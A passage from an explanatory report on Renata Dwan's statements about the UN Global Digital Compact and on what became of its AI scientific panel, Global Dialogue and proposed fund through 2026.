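Dwan gave her fullest public account of the compact on 30 May 2024, at a Geneva meeting linked to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit held in 2003 and 2005 whose goals for digital development are still in use. Digital Watch's *Stocktaking exercise of the Global Digital Compact process* (2024) includes a machine-made transcript of the meeting. Some of the moderator's words appear under Dwan's name, so the substance of her remarks is more certain than the wording.

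The moderator, Henri Eli Monceau, who represented the organisation of French-speaking countries, began by asking what the draft lacked. Dwan said it didn't explain how states would carry out its goals and didn't settle who would pay. She thought the first gap was normal in a text for heads of state, which sets priorities and leaves the details for later. The second would be harder, but she hoped that the following year would bring funds, or pledges from governments and companies.

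She was more enthusiastic about the draft's aims, and complained that people in Geneva had spent the week discussing institutions instead. The draft tied digital policy to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. It was also meant to help poorer countries produce digital goods and services as well as buy them. She singled out digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems through which governments can deliver services to many people, and credited India's presidency of the G20 with putting it on the international agenda.

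Dwan described an agreement in which states would set priorities and measurable targets together, while national programmes, regional bodies such as the African Union, and partnerships with companies would carry out most of the work. Countries would report through the UN's existing yearly review of the development goals, and a periodic high-level meeting would keep the effort visible.

This makes sense for a subject as broad as digital policy, since no office in New York can lay cables or train teachers in every country. But it did not solve the financing problem. If delivery depends on national programmes, the countries furthest behind have the least to spend on it, and a review can show that they missed a target without helping them reach it. Sorina Teleanu, an analyst at the Diplo Foundation who spoke at the same event, raised a related point after hearing the ambassador of Mauritius ask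 about the attention to AI in places that still lacked electricity.

### Geneva, New York and the number of UN bodies

States negotiated the compact in New York, while much of the UN's technical work on digital policy takes place in Geneva. A diplomat from the Belgian mission asked how the two would fit together. She said that Geneva had the expertise and colleagues in New York kept having to ask for it, and that people outside government could take part more easily in Geneva.

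Dwan had worked in both cities and agreed that Geneva was more open to civil society. She thought New York's advantage was that the General Assembly forces everyone to deal with a subject together, while Geneva's specialised bodies can diverge. New York is also where states discuss development as a whole. Diplomats already worked across both cities on arms control and humanitarian aid, and she saw no reason they couldn't do the same for the compact. She was more worried that the compact would become a conversation within the UN, when most of the work would happen in countries that didn't closely follow discussions in either city.

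A participant whom Dwan addressed as an Indian colleague complained that UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and a UN advisory body were all dealing with AI, and now the compact proposed more. He said his government didn't know where to send people and couldn't speak at every event. He wanted one body for all technology. A Swiss official wrote in to suggest that the UN, which was short of money, should build on existing processes such as the World Summit on the Information Society.

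Dwan accepted that there was a problem but rejected the idea of a single body. Health, farming and education all have a digital side, so she thought no one institution could cover the whole subject. The compact would instead set priorities and help UN bodies coordinate, and under one proposal, the envoy's office would do this. She doubted that anyone could cut the number of events.

She was right that one body couldn't absorb every digital question, but that answered only part of the complaint, because a small delegation still has to follow each new meeting, however well the UN coordinates them. Her answer also favoured her own office, which was proposing to simplify the system by taking on a larger role in it. She didn't address his question about where the proposed AI panel and fund would be housed.

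Teleanu gave the compact a better defence by asking what exactly it duplicated. She thought it created little, apart from a few new proposals on AI and data. She was concerned about scheduling, because states faced separate reviews of the compact, WSIS and the development goals. Dwan was open to changing the timing of the compact's review and having it use the results of the WSIS review, due in 2025. She also suggested adding digital targets to the development goals, such as a digital skills target under the education goal.

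On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly decided to give the envoy's office a larger role by turning it into the new UN office, and by February 2025 Guterres had set up a steering committee to plan how to carry out the compact, according to Doa.

### Arguing over words

Jérôme Bellion-Jourdan, a former EU diplomat, asked why governments were still negotiating a text about new technology in the old way. Dwan largely agreed with him. She said arguments over wording often hide what negotiators are trying to achieve and don't encourage them to solve problems, for example by asking why a third of the world is still offline or which incentives have failed.

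She thought the compact had improved on the usual method in some respects. It was non-binding, so states could agree on it faster than on a treaty. Its targets and regular reviews would make it easier to update. The consultations had reached well beyond governments, and the open call for contributions let anyone read what the European Union, China or Nokia had asked for.

These changes make a negotiation more open and its result easier to revise, but they don't solve the problem she had just described, which was that governments still bargained over sentences in the final months. Monceau pointed to another weakness. Many delegations in New York had told him they had no digital experts and very few staff. Publishing documents online helps these countries only if someone has time to read them.

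### Affiliations since the compact

By June 2026, Chatham House's page for the aid paper by Cliffe and Dwan listed her as a former senior consulting fellow. An undated page from the Center on International Cooperation in New York, still online in July 2026, lists her as a non-resident fellow there and as still at Chatham House. Chatham House is the better authority on its own staff, so that fellowship has probably ended, at some point after February 2024. The centre is more likely to be right about her fellowship there.

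## What has she said about governing AI, and what became of the UN proposals?

Dwan made her fullest public statement on AI in a CNN interview in December 2024, less than three months after world leaders adopted the compact. The interview took place at the Doha Forum, a yearly policy conference in Qatar, and CNN published an edited version.

She worried mainly about inequality. AI might let poorer countries skip stages of development, for example by modernising and automating their health services. But many of them lack the data needed to train AI models and have little access to new AI products, so they could also fall further behind.

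She described two extreme positions in the debate about AI, one that it will solve every problem and make everybody rich, and the other that it will take control of humanity or help people make weapons of mass destruction. She said that international work on the safety of the most advanced models, and on keeping humans in control, was "really critical". But she thought governments also had to consider the risk that AI would widen existing divides within and between countries. She wanted societies to get better at handling threats to reliable information, and the UN to work much more closely with technology companies than it was used to.

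These concerns need different remedies, because testing an advanced model before its release does little for a country with no data centres, and a training programme in that country won't make the model safer. Dwan wanted both and didn't say which should come first if money or diplomatic attention ran short.

The interview is her last known public statement on AI. She appears to have published nothing on the subject in 2025 or 2026, so her opinion of the bodies the UN has since created is unknown.

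### From global technology to global governance

Dwan told CNN that AI "is a global technology, and its governance must be global". Her reasons were that its raw materials come from around the world, its data crosses borders and its leading developers work internationally.

The same is true of many products that countries regulate separately. Cars and medicines have international supply chains, but national authorities decide which ones companies may sell. Dwan's facts support the narrower conclusion that governments should try to make their rules compatible.

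Harm that crosses borders is a better reason for global rules. If one country lets a company release a model that helps people attack computer networks, strict laws in other countries offer limited protection. Dwan mentioned such dangers later in the interview but didn't use them to make this argument.

She also pointed out that many governments want their own AI systems, but few can supply the energy that large data centres need. This is a good reason to share computing power and expertise, but it doesn't settle who should write the rules.

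Someone who prefers national rules could answer that countries disagree about privacy, policing and free speech, and that a parliament can pass and enforce laws, which the UN mostly can't. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) note in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the European Union already has binding testing requirements for some AI systems.

Other figures in the same paper could support the case for an agreement among a few leading states instead. The United States, China and the EU have more than half of the world's most powerful data centres. American and Chinese companies run over 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. If the worst dangers come from a handful of developers, the governments that can control those developers could deal with most of the problem. A few governments can also usually agree faster than all 193 UN member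 states.

Camelli and de Mooij work at the New York University centre where Dwan is a fellow, though she isn't an author of their paper. They concede that the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, can move faster on technical standards. But they argue that rules made by a small group would reflect its members' power, and that existing international AI initiatives leave out 118 countries.

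Their case is mostly about fairness, and it is strongest on who gets access to AI, which is Dwan's main concern. An agreement among a few countries could do more for the safety of the most advanced models, provided the United States and China both joined. That looks difficult too. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart.

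Dwan asked for less than the term "global governance" might suggest. In May 2024 she praised the work that groups of states were doing outside the UN. In Doha she defended the compact's yearly dialogue as a way for countries to learn from each other. A forum like that can exist alongside national laws and smaller agreements, and it doesn't need a global regulator.

### The three proposals in May 2024

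Dwan explained the compact's AI proposals at the Geneva meeting on 30 May 2024. According to the Digital Watch transcript, Sorina Teleanu had just described the first proposal, a scientific panel, as a body that would seek consensus on risks. Dwan said instead that the panel was meant less to look at risk than to help all countries follow trends and new developments.

The second proposal was a yearly dialogue where countries could compare their approaches to governing AI. The third was a fund for things countries couldn't do alone, such as gathering large data sets and obtaining computing power.

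The table compares the draft from that month, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Rev.1*, with the text that states adopted in September.

| Proposal | Draft, May 2024 | Compact, September 2024 | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Assesses risks and opportunities; helps develop common methods and ways to reduce risk | Makes "impact, risk and opportunity assessments" | 40 members; preliminary report in July |
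| Yearly meeting | "Contact group" of government experts on AI safety and governance | Global Dialogue for governments and "all relevant stakeholders" | First full session in July |
| Fund | Opens in 2025 with $100 million in voluntary contributions | Guterres to suggest voluntary ways of financing AI training and resources | Still a proposal |

Teleanu's account of the panel was closer to the draft than Dwan's. Assessing risk was among the panel's main tasks in May, and states kept that task in September. Dwan was right that the panel would also share knowledge, but she understated its work on risk.

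Her description of the dialogue was closer to the final text than to the draft. She spoke of a meeting of everyone involved in AI governance, whereas the draft proposed a group of government experts, supported by wider discussions. She may have known which way the talks were going, or she may have been paraphrasing loosely.

Camelli and de Mooij trace the panel and the dialogue to the recommendations of an advisory body that Guterres convened in 2023.

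### The scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set the terms for the panel and the dialogue on 26 August 2025, when it adopted the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. Both bodies are limited to non-military AI, so they can't take up the work on weapons that UNIDIR did under Dwan. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) questioned how this limit would apply to technology with both civilian and military uses.

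The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or affiliation, and none can work for the UN. They must disclose conflicts of interest before their appointment and throughout their term. Each year they summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, without telling governments which policies to adopt.

Rich and poor countries both welcomed the resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, called it a balanced foundation but said help with building AI capacity remained a priority. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence.

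The panel's independence had been difficult to negotiate. Tony Oweke, who had represented the developing countries' bloc in UN talks on AI, described the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel's administration and more say in nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies, but four of its members work mainly for such companies in the United States. Disclosing those interests does not remove them, but a panel with nobody from industry would have less direct knowledge of the most advanced systems.

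Oweke compared the AI panel with the UN's climate science body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help choose the IPCC's questions and approve its summaries for policymakers, and a full cycle of reports takes six or seven years. The AI panel reports every year and has much more freedom, but it has less time for review. Governments may also find it easier to ignore a report they had no part in. The resolution left the panel to write most of its own procedures, although many members were new to the UN and met mainly online.

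Staffing was another problem. Oweke wrote that states didn't want to entrust the panel's secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the successor to the office Dwan had advised. But in 2025 Chatham House described that office as the secretariat and worried that it would depend on donations, some from technology firms. The resolution doesn't name a lead office. It asks the Secretary-General to find staff support across the UN within existing resources, and encourages voluntary contributions, which must be made public.

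The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, according to Lennon and Mohamed's *Putting humans at the centre*, and the panel first met on 3 March. Its co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that the experts completed a preliminary report in three months. They warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Risk was therefore more prominent in the panel's early work than Dwan's 2024 description had suggested.

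### The Geneva dialogue

The Global Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the written suggestions in the consultations beforehand came from Asia and Africa. Civil society groups sent more suggestions than any other kind of participant.

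By these measures the dialogue was unusually inclusive, but attendance doesn't show how much influence participants had. Aneja and Gupta said it was unclear how far the organisers would use the suggestions. Chatham House had also warned in 2025 that holding the sessions in Geneva and New York could exclude people who couldn't afford the trip or get a visa.

The United States was the most important absence. Aneja and Gupta described it as outside the dialogue or on its margins, and thought its position could influence smaller countries that follow its lead. Its absence is also a serious problem for Dwan's idea of global governance, because a forum open to every country can do little about companies whose own government stays away.

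The states that did take part had different priorities. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights in the statements by Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. These omissions are weak evidence of opposition, especially as states had already accepted human rights as a topic for the dialogue in the 2025 resolution. Still, the statements suggest that states could agree more easily on access to AI, which EJIL: Talk! described as the subject most likely to produce commitments.

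Dwan's main concern was access too, but Aneja and Gupta questioned the assumption that more access is always good. They wanted the dialogue to ask who profits when AI spreads, whether it works in development projects, and which companies and governments are responsible for the harm it causes. Dwan had acknowledged that AI could widen inequality, but she mostly discussed this as a danger for countries without the technology. Adopting AI can also leave a country worse off if the system works badly or the government uses it to watch citizens.

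Aneja and Gupta's other main criticism was that the dialogue cannot enforce anything. Chatham House had called the new bodies "mostly powerless" in 2025, though it thought they could still help establish non-binding norms. States chose to limit the dialogue to two days a year and have its chairs write a summary instead of negotiating a treaty.

The next session, in New York in May 2027, may have more effect. Its chairs must consult governments and try to agree on common priorities for AI governance. Those priorities will inform a review of the compact during the General Assembly session that starts in September 2027, when states may decide whether to continue the panel and the dialogue in their present form.

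### The fund

The fund has made the least progress. In the compact, states replaced the draft's $100 million target and 2025 opening date with a request for financing options. Guterres answered with a United Nations report on voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity-building. He was still asking for a fund in February 2026, in *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence* (Guterres, 2026).

The UN-run AI fund was still a proposal that July, when Bradley McNeil, a researcher at McMaster University in Canada, criticised it in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (2026). The panel's preliminary report had warned that a few companies and countries control most of the resources needed for AI, and had supported the fund as a way to help others gain access. McNeil argued that if the same companies supplied the fund with money, computing power or models,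 the countries it helped would remain dependent on them. For example, a government might build its own data centre and still need American chips, cloud services and models.

This risk is real, but it depends on how the fund spends its money. Paying for local data sets and trained engineers would give countries more independence than handing out credits for a foreign company's cloud service. Dwan's May 2024 description of the fund covered data sets, skills and computing power, so either result was possible.

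The more immediate problem is finding donors. Chatham House noted in 2025 that American cuts to UN funding were one of several obstacles to starting the fund. Guterres, the fund's most prominent advocate, is also stepping down after ten years as Secretary-General (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). The campaign for the fund will therefore need a new leader.
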